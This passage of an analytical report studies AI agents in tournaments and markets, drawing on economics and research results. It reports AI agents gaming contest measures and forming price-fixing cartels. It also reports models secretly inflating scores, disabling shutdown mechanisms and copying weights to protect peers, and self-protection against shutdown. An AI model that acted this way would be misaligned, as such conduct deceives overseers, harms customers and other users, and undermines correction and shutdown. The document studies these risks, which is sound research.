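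Three people also judged whether the documents were relevant to the query, and relevance in the table is the average number who said yes. The rivals are untrained copies of the same model.

| | Trained agent | Untrained rival |
|---|---|---|
| Wins in round 1 | 88% | 2% |
| Relevance in round 1 | 2.73 | 1.83 |
| Wins in round 30 | 72% | 14% |
| Relevance in round 30 | 2.23 | 2.30 |

At first, the agent that won more often also wrote more relevant documents. By round 30 it still won five times as often as its rival, but people no longer found its documents more relevant. The competitions against other models followed the same pattern. The trained agent won 66% of final rounds and an untrained rival won 6%, but their relevance scores were almost equal, at 2.80 and 2.77 on a scale from 0 to 3. That scale could miss small differences in quality, but such small differences are unlikely to justify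 so many wins.

The agent that had won 60% of rounds under the ranking program it trained on won only 27% to 29% under three others, so most of its advantage was specific to that program. But an agent trained on a different ranking program won 44% to 58% under programs it had not trained on, so this dependence isn't inevitable.

Mordo and colleagues also checked whether the edited documents stayed faithful to the originals. In a separate test with a single round of editing, the original supported 41% of the trained agent's sentences and 79% of those by students who had competed for rank, on a scale where an unedited document scores 100%. The untrained version of the model scored even lower, at 35%, so training doesn't explain the difference. A larger untrained model, Gemma 2 27B, scored 94% and rose slightly higher in the rankings than the trained agent. Contestants can therefore rise in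 a ranking without distorting their material, at least if they are capable enough.

### What a rising Elo rating shows

Co-Scientist's hypotheses could also drift towards whatever its ranking agent rates highly, since the system keeps revising the hypotheses that get high ratings. Gottweis and colleagues ran it on 203 research goals and divided each run into ten equal periods. The highest Elo rating among the hypotheses from each period rose over the run, as did the average of the top ten. Looking only at the top hypotheses inflates the ratings, as in best-of-N, but it should inflate all ten periods about equally, so the rise shows that the ranking agent did rate later hypotheses higher.

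The ranking agent might have preferred these hypotheses because they were better science, or because they suited its taste. The system could produce either kind, because it adds the meta-review agent's lessons from the debates to the other agents' prompts. If the ranking agent favoured elaborate mechanisms, this feedback could lead the other agents to propose them. Gottweis and colleagues point out that the system doesn't directly optimise the Elo rating, but it does learn from the debates that determine the rating.

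Tests on questions with known answers suggest that at least some of the improvement is real. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, revision by the evolution agent raised precision from 70.9% to 75.4%. The reflection agent's reviews were less impressive. Its chance of rating a random correct answer above a random wrong one, which would be 0.5 for guessing, was 0.643 on GPQA, or 0.651 when it could search the web.

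Searching affected novelty ratings much more. When the agent reviewed ideas scientists had already published, it rated their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool and 2.38 with one. A judge without a search tool may reward a contestant for rewording an old idea.

Biomedical experts compared Co-Scientist's output with that of three language models on 11 research goals, without knowing which system had produced each output. They ranked Co-Scientist 2.36 on average, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. This was the best average of the four, but random ranking would give 2.5, and with only 11 goals, chance alone would typically shift the average by about 0.3. The experts also rated Co-Scientist highest for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is too small for reliable conclusions.

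Co-Scientist's lead was much clearer in the Elo ratings, where it finished well ahead of other language models and the experts' own best guesses on 15 goals, including these 11. But it had revised its hypotheses using feedback from this kind of tournament, and its competitors had not. Four other language models also preferred Co-Scientist's output when they acted as judges, which makes a quirk of its own ranking agent a less likely explanation, though they could share that agent's biases.

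Laboratory results are better evidence that Co-Scientist finds useful ideas. Cancer specialists chose five drugs from its 30 top-ranked candidates for treating a type of leukaemia, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells. Experts chose three more drugs from a list of more novel candidates, and one had a clear effect. But these results partly reflect the experts' choices, and the laboratory tested only highly ranked candidates. Researchers would also have to test candidates that the ranking agent rejected to find out whether a higher rating means a better chance of success. Gottweis and colleagues call for more objective measures that go beyond current ranking systems.

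### A contest in which the contestants chose the measure

Unlike in Co-Scientist, the contestants chose the criteria themselves in several episodes of Anthropic's experiment with conflicting instructions. Three copies of Mythos 5, each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, proposed and ran a contest to see which version performed best.

In reasoning that Anthropic quotes, the copy that had to use Rust, a language known for fast programs, planned to propose that everyone agree on an objective criterion they could all verify. It noted that "Rust likely wins such a bake-off". It called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled" and its best honest route to a legitimate takeover of the program.

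The Rust copy also considered which measures would look neutral enough for the others to accept but still probably favour Rust. It wrote in its reasoning that it should be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", which means picking a measure for the result it will give. Rust won, and the copies that had to use Go and TypeScript accepted the result and let the Rust copy take over, although this meant abandoning their own users' instructions.

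The Rust copy gamed this contest by steering the choice of measure. Anthropic's account mentions no faked results, and speed is a real advantage in a program, but another reasonable measure might have produced another winner. For example, Go programs usually compile faster than Rust programs, and more web developers know TypeScript. In Haupt and colleagues' formula, the Rust copy was choosing the weights when it already knew what each contestant did well.

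The actual dispute was about whose instructions should prevail, and no measure of performance could have settled it. The users had not asked for the fastest program or agreed to be bound by a contest. A person or an orchestrator with authority over all three copies could have chosen one language. Anthropic presents the contest as an example of a trade-off in which agents that can resolve problems by themselves become harder for people to oversee and correct.

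The episode shows that a model can reason this way, but not how often it does, because Anthropic doesn't report the number of contests or how often the proposed measure favoured the copy that suggested it. A biased contest is less destructive than the lockouts and hidden programs in other episodes. The losing copies were the same model as the winner and presumably also knew that Rust is fast, so they may have agreed to a contest they expected to lose.

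## How contestants collude with one another

Sabotage and metric gaming help one contestant beat the others. Contestants can also gain by agreeing not to compete, because someone wins the prize even if nobody works hard. A study of fruit pickers suggests that people behave as this theory predicts. The evidence on AI agents comes from simulated markets and teams with a shared task, not from orchestrator-run tournaments.

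### Why two contestants gain by slacking

In Lazear and Rosen's model, the contestant with the better result wins, however poor both results are. If two equal contestants each add the same amount of effort, the gap between them stays the same, so the extra work leaves them worse off without changing either one's chance of winning.

In the earlier example, where the winner gets 10 and the loser nothing, each contestant spends 0.75 on effort and sabotage and expects a payoff of 4.25. If both did nothing, each would still win half the time and expect a payoff of 5.

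Either contestant could then cheat by going back to its usual effort and sabotage while its rival stays idle. This would give it a lead of 1.5 points. Each point adds 10 percentage points, so its chance of winning rises from 50% to 65%. Its payoff is 6.5 − 0.75 = 5.75, and the rival's drops to 3.5. The table shows one contestant's expected payoff.

| | Rival idles | Rival competes |
|---|---|---|
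| Contestant idles | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Contestant competes | 5.75 | 4.25 |

Contestants choosing whether to compete or idle face a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players would be better off if both cooperated, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Here, cooperating means idling and defecting means competing. If the contestants meet only once, they have no reason to keep a promise to idle unless somebody can enforce it.

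The contestants could make a narrower deal to keep working but stop sabotaging each other. The organiser would welcome that, and each contestant would get a payoff of 4.5. But they would each get more if both idled, so two contestants that trust each other enough to give up sabotage have a reason to give up work as well.

### When the deal holds

The threat of future competition can enforce the deal if the same contestants may meet again. Suppose there is always a chance δ of another round, and each contestant will compete in every later round if the other cheats. Cheating gains 0.75 once (5.75 instead of 5) and loses 0.75 in each round after that (4.25 instead of 5). The expected number of later rounds is δ / (1 − δ), so the deal holds if

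0.75 × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 0.75

which means that δ must be at least one half. Smaller prizes would not break up this deal. If the organiser paid 7.5 and 2.5 instead of 10 and 0, the gain from cheating and the later loss would both shrink to about 0.19, and the threshold would still be one half.

Collusion also requires that the contestants not know which round is the last. If they know, nothing deters them from breaking their agreement in that round. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

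Colluding contestants also need to be able to detect cheating. A cheat wins 65% of rounds, but an honest partner has a 17% chance of winning at least seven rounds out of ten by luck. Contestants who learn only who won would therefore take a long time to recognise a cheat. Sub-agents that can read one another's code or progress logs would have much better evidence.

Most best-of-N contests do not meet these conditions. A sub-agent that stops running after it submits its repair has no later rounds to lose, even if its orchestrator holds thousands of contests a week. Contests are more likely to meet the conditions when the same sub-agents stay on a project for days and compete for one task after another.

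### Free effort, and a third contestant

A deal to slack saves effort, so it is worth making only if the contestants have a reason to save effort. If nothing were deducted from their payoffs for effort or sabotage, the payoffs of the two contestants in the example would add up to 10 whatever they did. One contestant could gain only what the other lost, so no agreement could benefit both.

This may be the normal situation for a sub-agent, because it doesn't pay for its tokens. Even a fixed budget gives it a reason to save tokens only if it can carry unused ones over to a later task.

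When there is a third contestant, the other two can gain by colluding against it, even if saving effort has no value to them. Three equal contestants competing for a prize of 10 expect 3.33 each. If A and B work together to eliminate C, they expect 5 each.

Agreements like this also weaken the protection against sabotage that Konrad found in larger contests, because the members of a pact can share both the effort and the benefit of an attack. Suppose corrupting C's test data takes effort worth a quarter of the prize. The attack would raise A's expected winnings by only a sixth of the prize, so A would not do it alone. It would raise the combined expected winnings of A and B by a third of the prize, so both would gain by splitting the effort. In a contest of five, one attacker gains a twentieth of the prize on average from removing a rival, whereas four attackers acting together gain a fifth,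 the victim's entire share.

Members of a coalition can help each other as well as harm their rivals. If A finds the timing fault behind the logout test and tells only B, both are more likely to beat C. The orchestrator may still get a good repair, but it ends up with closer to two independent attempts than the three it set up.

Coalitions may not last, however, if the winner can share the prize, as it might with computing power, because whoever is left out can always offer one of the members a larger share. If A and B plan to split 10 units equally, for example, C can offer A 6 of the 10 units to change sides, and B can then make a better offer to A or C.

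### Fruit pickers who could see one another

Contestants can reach the same outcome without exchanging messages. One can ease off, see whether the other does too, and go back to competing if it doesn't. In the example, the contestant that eases off first loses 0.75 a round until its rival responds, so this makes sense only for contestants that expect many rounds and can see what the others are doing.

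Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005) found behaviour of this kind on a British fruit farm, which they describe in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*. For the first part of the season, a picker's pay depended on how fast they worked compared with everyone else in the field that day:

hourly pay = fixed hourly amount × own picking speed / average picking speed

If all the pickers worked half as fast, their pay would not change. One picker who sped up would earn more but would raise the average and reduce the others' pay. Partway through the season, the farm switched to a piece rate, under which one picker's speed did not reduce another's pay. The average worker became at least 50% more productive.

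Working beside friends made pickers hold back more under relative pay but made no difference under the piece rate. Under relative pay, they did not hold back on shrubs tall enough to hide them from one another. Bandiera and colleagues conclude that pure altruism can't explain the slower picking, since pickers who simply cared about the others would have slowed down out of sight as well. The pattern fits an unspoken agreement among people who lived and worked together for months and could put pressure on anyone who broke it.

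Every picker was paid and nobody won a prize, so the scheme was not a tournament. But as in a tournament, the group as a whole earned no more by working harder. Sub-agents in separate worktrees are more like the pickers who could not see one another behind the tall shrubs, and those with a shared progress log are more like the pickers who could. Unlike the pickers, sub-agents have no friendships at stake and usually will not work together for a whole season.

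### Copies that reason alike

Copies of one model could also reach the same outcome in a single contest, without watching each other. Suppose a contestant believes that its rival, being a copy, will make the same choice as it does with probability r. If the contestant treats its own choice as evidence of what the rival will do, it expects

- 5r + 3.5(1 − r) from idling
- 4.25r + 5.75(1 − r) from competing

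Idling looks better if r is above 0.75. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because the contestant's choice doesn't cause the rival's, and competing yields 0.75 more whatever the rival has chosen. But a contestant that accepts the reasoning needs no messages, later rounds or way to detect cheating in order to collude.

Similarity alone doesn't lead to cooperation, though, because copies can also all decide to compete. Anthropic observed this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, described in the same August 2026 post as its pricing game. Although the agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which cut their total rewards. The post gives no details of the rounds or payoffs, so the agents may have defected because they knew the game was about to end. In a tournament, defecting means working hard, so this result would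 benefit an orchestrator, at least if the extra effort went into the repair and not into sabotage.

### Price-fixing in a simple market

Agents in the pricing game behaved differently. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product at the same wholesale price, and told each to maximise its own profits. Economists call this Bertrand competition. If customers all buy from the cheapest seller, any seller can take the whole market by charging slightly less than the others, so sellers that compete only once should charge little more than the wholesale price.

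When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents watched a public board of listings and matched one another's prices to the penny.

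A price agreement like this should be harder to sustain than the deal to slack. Suppose the wholesale price is 10, three sellers agree to charge 16, and 90 customers divide equally among them. Each seller earns 30 × 6 = 180 a round. A seller that charges 15.99 takes all 90 customers and earns about 539, but a price war then reduces everyone's profit to zero. With n sellers, the agreement holds only if the chance of another round is at least 1 − 1/n, which is two thirds for three sellers and seven eighths for eight. Nevertheless, Anthropic reports collusion as a general result of the game and mentions no group size at which it failed.

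The evidence is stronger for the games with a private channel, because the agents wrote their agreement down. Matching prices don't prove collusion. Sellers with equal costs would also match if they were competing as hard as possible, at just above 10 in this example, and copies of one model might calculate the same price independently. The important figure is how far above cost the prices settled, but Anthropic doesn't give it, or the number of games it ran.

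Copies of one model don't always collude when it would benefit them, and it is unclear why the agents cooperated over prices but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Price-fixing may come more easily because models were trained on a lot of writing about it, or because an instruction to maximise profit encourages it. The two games may also have differed in length or in how clearly agents could see what the others had done.

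### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses, has studied price-fixing in a longer and more realistic simulation. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on the money it has at the end. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can trade with and message each other. According to the online summary *Andon Labs*, the prompt included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents, so rank mattered as well as money.

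Those two goals conflict. A cartel that raises everyone's profits equally changes nobody's rank, so an agent that cares about rank has a reason to join the cartel and then cheat. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this in a game against Opus 5 and Kimi K3, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes. All three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. That reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64, but in a market where customers almost always choose the cheapest option, it could have nearly tripled Sol's sales while the others kept to the agreement.

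Other cartels lasted longer. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 agreed with a rival to charge $3 for water. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a later Claude model raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% after joining an agreement, and afterwards noted that "the collusion held perfectly". It also frequently threatened price wars against agents that stopped charging the agreed price. It told one that the agent "would bleed out first" in a race to the bottom and asked it to put its prices back up. The same threat holds the slacking deal together, but here the model stated it in a message.

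Changes in training seem to have affected how often Claude models behave like this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 says the previous version, Opus 4.7, had training focused on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour, and left it out for Opus 4.8.

Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 no longer deceived others or sought power over them, but that it still fixed prices, though less often. Anderson therefore overstated the change when he wrote that the cartels and other misconduct then disappeared. The system card's description of no clear misconduct concerns the solo version of the simulation, in which a model has no competitors to collude with. The card also does not list cartels among the effects of the training, so the link between the training and cartels comes from comparing successive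 versions of the model, which may have differed in other ways.

Leaving out the training also made Opus 4.8 easier to take advantage of. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 had, and it accepted prices about twice as high from honest ones. It may therefore be hard to teach an agent to protect its interests against others without also teaching it to exploit them.

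Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it played against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. It also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, though it still lied to suppliers about what other suppliers charged.

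Opus 5.5 played only four Arena games, and neither of its opponents colluded either. The opponents varied from test to test, which makes it hard to compare models. Still, collusion fell sharply between successive versions, from six games out of six to none in four, so capable models in a market evidently don't inevitably form cartels.

A model's reasons for declining to collude also matter, because one that refuses only for fear of being caught could accept when it thinks nobody is watching. Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down an agreement because it was "risky and probably against the rules", and Andon Labs judged that the model was more afraid of the consequences than concerned about ethics. The older Sonnet 4.5 had refused on the grounds that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. In one game, Opus 4.8 noticed that agents could report each other for unfair behaviour, decided that coordinating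 prices was not against the rules, and went ahead.

### Private channels in a cooperative team

An orchestrator's sub-agents rarely sell anything, and many are supposed to help one another. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined whether some members of a cooperative team would favour themselves to the others' detriment. In one of its three simulated workplaces, agents representing software engineers with different skills and limited time each choose a task from a shared list. The team scores more if they complete important tasks efficiently and don't duplicate work.

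To detect collusion in what agents do, the researchers use regret, the reward an agent missed by not making its best available choice, given what everyone else chose. If an agent's task earns 4 and another task would have earned 7, its regret is 3. The measure of collusion is

coalition advantage = average regret of outsiders − average regret of coalition members

If two members have an average regret of 1 and four outsiders an average of 3, the coalition's advantage is 2. Two agents may have an advantage just because they were lucky with their tasks, so the researchers compared the figure with the same pair's advantage in a run without the private channel. A judge model also read the messages and rated the signs of collusion from 0 to 5.

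In their main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they use it against the others. They tried this with 19 models. In a second version, they told the two agents to maximise their joint reward.

| Change compared with no private channel | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
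| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Eleven out of 19 is weak evidence, because about half the models would show an increase by chance even if the channel had no effect. Across all the models, the private channel alone raised the collusion rating, which reflects what agents wrote, by an average of 0.51 points, and this increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The coalition advantage, which reflects what agents did, rose by an average of 0.31, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero or negative.

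Even the change in what the agents wrote may be fairly innocent. The researchers' example of unprompted collusion includes an agent telling its partner, "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!", which is good advice for the whole team. The judge's scale gives 2 points for coordination that could be normal cooperation, so an average rise of half a point could reflect ordinary planning that the others couldn't see. The researchers also note that they can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of more opportunity to communicate.

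One model, GPT-4.1 mini, did change its actions. The private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18 over 50 paired runs (confidence interval 0.07 to 4.30). But the researchers picked this model because it scored high in the first ten runs, so the estimate is probably too high. They present it as exploratory.

Agents that did mean to collude often failed. They planned to favour themselves but then made choices that didn't, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". A pair based on the model Kimi K2 gained little even when allowed to choose first, although better tasks were available. Telling a pair to deceive the others worked less well than telling it to maximise its joint reward.

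Similarity between copies can also hinder collusion, because contestants that agree to share the easy wins still have to agree on who takes which. When colluding agents tried to steer the others by claiming authority, both colluders sometimes went for the same attractive task, which in the worst case raised their regret to 2.65 times what it had been without persuasion.

Collusion was more effective when the coalition controlled something the others needed. In a simulated hospital, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their goals more reliably than coalitions of departments alone. The same might happen in a tournament if one contestant also managed the test server.

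Anderson describes real incidents from 2026 in which agents that should have worked independently coordinated through channels nobody had set up for that purpose.

### Fixing prices and withholding effort

Agents that fix prices and contestants that withhold effort both stop competing, but they gain in different ways. A cartel takes more money from customers, so its members gain even if effort is no burden to them. Contestants can't enlarge a fixed prize, so they gain only by saving effort, which may be worth nothing to a sub-agent. Evidence that models readily form cartels therefore doesn't show that sub-agents would agree to withhold effort.

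The pricing evidence would apply more directly if an orchestrator let its sub-agents bid for work. Suppose it asks five of them how many tokens they need to repair the logout test and gives the job to the lowest bidder. If the sub-agents could keep unused tokens, they would be in much the same position as the agents in Anthropic's pricing game, and could agree never to ask for fewer than 50,000. They would not have this opportunity if the orchestrator chose among finished repairs and paid nothing for them.

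There is little evidence that AI agents agree to withhold effort. The agents in the pricing game and the Arena worked hard for their profits, and *COLOSSEUM* measured which agents got the better tasks, not how hard they tried. In Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as a deal to slack, the agents ended up competing. But that result may not carry over to real work, where defecting from the deal could mean spending tokens on a difficult repair rather than choosing a move in an abstract game.

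An experiment could test this by giving contestants a reason to limit their effort. Five copies would compete to repair one test after another, and each could save unused tokens for a later required task. Copies in some groups would see each other's progress, while those in other groups would work in isolation. Some groups would know that the current contest was the last, while others would expect more. If contestants were colluding, those that could see each other and expected to meet again should spend fewer tokens and make worse repairs.

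A drop in token use would not be enough on its own to show collusion, because contestants that can see each other's work might use fewer tokens by copying a good repair. Telling some contestants that a rival is working hard, as in the earlier test for tacit collusion, would help distinguish copying from collusion.

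## What goes wrong when agents judge one another

A contestant that can influence the judge has less need to improve its own work, and its influence is greatest when it is one of the judges. An orchestrator might ask its sub-agents to rank one another's repairs of the logout test, since they have all read the code. But a judge that also competes gains by marking its rivals down, and even one that isn't competing may favour a contestant and mark it up. Researchers have found both kinds of dishonesty in people and in language models, though none of their experiments involved a tournament run by an orchestrator.

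### Marking rivals down

Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, had 160 students, in groups of eight, address letters and stuff envelopes for half an hour. Each student then counted the envelopes the other seven had finished and rated the quality of one envelope from each, from 0 to 1. A US Postal Service letter carrier also counted and rated everything to provide a neutral standard.

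All the students earned about a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. In some groups the best producer also won $25. In half of these groups a supervisor alone decided who that was, while in the others the students' own counts and ratings were averaged with the supervisor's.

| Average per student | No bonus | Bonus, supervisor decides | Bonus, rivals' ratings count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes finished | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
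| Adjusted for quality, letter carrier's view | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Adjusted for quality, other students' view | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

When their ratings counted, students credited one another with two fewer envelopes than the letter carrier did. They still marked one another down by about one envelope when the supervisor alone decided the winner, even though this could not help them win. Roughly half of the markdown may therefore have been a reaction to being in a contest rather than an attempt to win it.

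A student who cared only about the bonus should have reported zero envelopes for everybody else, but only nine of about 280 counts were that blatant. Students lowered the quality ratings more freely. When a rival had finished as many envelopes as they had, they rated the rival's quality about 0.19 lower than the letter carrier did. They systematically undercounted a rival's envelopes only when the rival had finished more than they had. A sub-agent would likewise find it easier to mark down a rival's code for being "hard to maintain" than to misreport how many tests it passed.

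The prospect of unfair ratings also reduced the work done, from 14.8 envelopes to 12.3. Only 60% of the students whose rivals' ratings counted expected an accurate report of their output, and the drop in quality-adjusted output disappears once the analysis allows for this expectation. Carpenter and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the version they published in 2010, that a tournament raises effort only if contestants can't manipulate the ratings.

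Dishonest raters treat some rivals worse than others. Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024), in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, studied 38 million ratings on Threadless, a website where members submit designs and score one another's. In their model, contestants can give a rival the lowest score, 0, or give themselves the highest, 1. If a strong design deserves 0.8 and a weak one 0.3, a zero takes 0.8 from the strong design but only 0.3 from the weak one, so strong rivals make better targets. A perfect self-rating adds 0.7 to the weak design but only 0.2 to the strong one, so weak contestants gain more from promoting themselves.

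In their ratings, less skilled members promoted themselves, while more skilled ones increasingly marked down their closest competitors and were lenient towards members who posed no threat. Riedl and colleagues compared the ratings members gave in weeks when they were competing and in weeks when they weren't. A change in the site's rating rules and another in its incentives helped rule out other explanations. Because skilled members were harsh to some members and lenient to others, an organiser who looked only at a judge's average score could miss the sabotage.

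People seem to mark rivals down because they are competing for something only a few can have. *Manipulation and peer mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2024) describes a laboratory art competition in which participants gave direct competitors lower scores when the winners had to share a prize. When any number of people could win the full prize, participants scored competitors and others about the same.

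### Language models that review their competitors

Besides the numerical simulation mentioned earlier, *When Reviews Gate Access* tested whether language models do the same, using 90 simulated conferences in which models made the decisions. Fifty agents wrote papers and reviewed one another's over ten rounds. Four reviewers scored each paper, and the conference accepted the top 27%. In some versions, every agent could submit three papers a round. In others, an agent's limit depended on its earlier papers' scores, so a low score could also keep a competitor out of later rounds.

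In the simulation, a reviewer knows a paper's honest score and can report either that score or one two steps lower, such as 5 instead of 8. The organiser audits 1% of dishonest reviews and bars those reviewers from submitting for two rounds. An agent that submits three papers a round would normally have about 1.6 accepted over two rounds, so each dishonest review loses it only about 0.016 acceptances on average. The prompt also listed the lower score as an option, which probably raised the rate of sabotage, as a similar list did in Kanchi's experiment.

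Ten of the fifty agents belonged to two rings of five, whose members could also give one another's papers the top score. The table shows how often agents took the chance to sabotage a competitor when each agent could submit three papers.

| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Agents outside the rings | 12% | 13% |
| Ring members told to maximise the ring's acceptances | 75% | 30% |
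| Ring members told to count only their own | 39% | 26% |

Agents with no allies sabotaged about one competitor in eight when they had the chance. Ring members had a stronger reason to do so, since a place freed by sabotage is five times as likely to go to a ring of five as to one agent acting alone. But ring members told to count only their own papers still sabotaged more often than outsiders, although they had no more to gain. Simply belonging to a group seems to have made the models harsher towards everyone else.

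Sabotage didn't reduce the total value of the papers accepted in the DeepSeek conferences. With the three-paper limit, that value was about 8% higher than in honest conferences, probably because authors submitted nothing only 7% of the time instead of 13%. The conference accepts a fixed share of submissions, so more submissions mean more accepted papers. An orchestrator that keeps only one repair wouldn't get this benefit.

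### Why a supervisor may cover for a worker

A judge that isn't competing has no incentive to mark rivals down, but it can still favour a contestant. Tirole's 1985 working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, published as an article in 1986, explains how such favouritism affects an organisation. In his example, an owner employs a worker who makes parts and a supervisor who inspects a sample of them. The owner sees only that the parts arrive, and relies on the supervisor to report how many are faulty.

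A supervisor who earns a fixed salary and can't be paid in secret has no reason to lie. The owner can then encourage careful work by paying the worker less when the supervisor reports more faults. But this pay scheme also gives the worker a reason to bribe the supervisor. If secret payments are possible and a clean report is worth 10 to the worker, the worker can offer the supervisor 4 for one, and both are better off. An owner who foresees this learns nothing from a clean report and has no reason to employ a supervisor.

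The supervisor becomes useless in this example because the owner has no other evidence of quality. If customers later return faulty parts, the owner can make the supervisor's pay depend on the returns. Similarly, an orchestrator can check a judge's report against anything it learns later about the repair, such as whether users can still log in.

Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French state tobacco company usually sided with their workers, which made it hard for managers to get reliable information from the foremen. Tirole expects people who collude to secretly reward each other mostly in ways other than money, which is easier in long relationships because each side can return a favour later. He suggests this is one reason organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. Sub-agents have no salary to share, but if they judge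 one contest and compete in the next, they can trade good scores.

### Judges that protect other agents

Some models raise another agent's score without getting anything in return. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) tested eight models as a critic agent at a fictional company. In one task, the critic scored another agent's answers, which were so poor that an honest score would get that agent shut down. Nobody asked the critic to prevent the shutdown. It learned about the other agent, and how well the two had worked together, from information it came across during the task.

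All eight models sometimes acted to protect the other agent. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, to get the score over the threshold. In some cases a critic inflated scores only when it thought people weren't monitoring it. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, refusing tasks that would lead to a shutdown, calling them unethical and arguing that the other agent deserved an appeal.

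The highest rates are for acts more drastic than raising a score. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had worked well with the other agent. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other agent's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to another server in up to 97% of trials. A judge that can only write scores can do neither, so these figures don't show how often such a judge would inflate a score.

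An independent replication with five of the models confirmed that critics protected other agents, and that they generally did so more after a good working relationship. Its 50 trials for each combination of model, task and relationship were enough to confirm the direction of the effect but not its exact size. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than twenty. The original researchers also got different results when they retested Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, so the model may have changed.

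The replication gives less support to the idea that models are loyal to other AI systems. The four models tested protected a human employee facing dismissal about as much as an agent facing shutdown. A general reluctance to cause harm would explain this at least as well as loyalty. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the protective behavior. In tasks that tested whether critics would copy weights, it made Gemini 3 Flash more protective, and GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so.

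A judge that raises scores to protect other agents does the most damage when agents have to reach a fixed score, because it can save all of them. In a contest with one winner, adding two points to every score doesn't change who wins, and the judge can't save one contestant without making another lose. The danger in such a contest is that the judge may favour a contestant it has worked with before.

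If the judge is also a contestant, competition could lead it to score its rivals too low and protectiveness could lead it to score them too high. These experiments don't show which would prevail. Some evidence suggests that having peers also makes models more protective of themselves. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, asked four models to make decisions about their own shutdown. GPT-4o protected itself in 1% of cases when the scenario mentioned no other agent and in 43% when it mentioned one. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 2% to 83%. A contestant that scores its own repair might therefore be less honest if it knows about its rivals, although Yang's models faced shutdown, not the loss of a contest.

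### Self-preference, names and harsh judges

Judges can distort a ranking even when they have nothing to gain and nobody to protect. In *AGENTS-AS-PEERS*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write 420 questions, answer all of them and score every answer from 1 to 10, with no prize at stake. The models scored the answers three times: once when they could see which model had written each answer, once when the answers always appeared in the same order, and once when the researchers hid the names and shuffled the order.

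Margalit and colleagues found that, even with the names hidden, most models scored their own answers higher than the other models scored those answers. Several showed almost no gap, or scored their own answers lower than the others did. The researchers could not tell whether the higher self-scores came from models recognising their own style, preferring the kind of answer they tend to write, or judging everyone generously. Showing the names raised some models' scores and lowered others', so a contestant's reputation can help or hurt it.

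The order of the answers also affected the scores. The model whose answers always came first scored 0.39 points higher than when the order was shuffled. Since the same model always came first, the gain may partly reflect something about its answers.

Self-scores were also less accurate. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people and models into common misconceptions, the scores models received from other models had a correlation of 0.904 with their accuracy, compared with 0.538 for the scores they gave themselves.

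Self-preference should matter less if the judge and all the contestants are copies of one model, because the judge would favour every entry about equally. It matters more when an orchestrator gives a task to several models, as Cursor's /best-of-n command does, and one of them also picks the winner. This is one argument for using a judge from another model family.

Olckers and Walsh point out that leaving out self-scores creates a smaller problem. Suppose A gives its own repair 10 and B's repair 9, while B, a harsher judge, gives A's repair 6 and its own 5. Both think A's repair is one point better. But without the self-scores, A is left with 6 and B with 9, so B wins because A's generous scoring helps only B.

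Among the 12 models, the more generous judges tended to receive lower scores, with a correlation of −0.685. This arithmetic explains at most a little of that, since each model had 11 other judges. Weaker models may also be less critical.

### Rules under which ratings can't help the rater

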